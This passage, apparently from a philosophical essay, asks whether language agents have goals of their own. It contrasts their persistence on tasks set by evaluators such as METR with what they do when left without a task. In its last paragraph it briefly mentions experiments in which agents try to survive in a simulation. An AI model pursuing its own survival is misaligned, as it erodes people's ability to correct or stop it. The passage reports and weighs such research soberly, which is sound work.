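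Functionalists can explain the evidence on assigned tasks more easily than the evidence on preferences. An observer can predict a coding agent well by assuming that it is trying to fix a bug. But to predict what Llama writes by assuming that it admires one country more than another, the observer also has to know whether it is writing for a school or a news site.

### Competence and ownership

Language agents show that a system can behave in a goal-directed way without a body. They work towards a specified result for a long time, detect when a step has failed and try something else, yet they have no body through which to sense or move and no condition they must keep within a range. People with bodies wrote the text from which the agents learned, which explains where the ability came from, but the agents now exercise it without a body.

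METR's tests don't address the claim that having goals of one's own requires a body, or at least bodily needs. METR decides what each task is and what counts as finishing it, whether the task takes one minute or 16 hours. A longer horizon shows that an agent can work toward a standard through more steps and setbacks. It can't show that the standard is the agent's own, because no part of the test depends on where the standard comes from.

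In people, too, persistence at an assigned task reveals little about what they want. A builder may follow a client's plans for a year, but we learn more about her own goals from what she does when no client is paying, or from what she refuses to build. For language agents, the comparable evidence comes from experiments in which they run without an assigned task, choose between tasks or try to survive in a simulation. These experiments also have the smallest samples and the most obvious alternative explanation, which is that the models are repeating what people have written.
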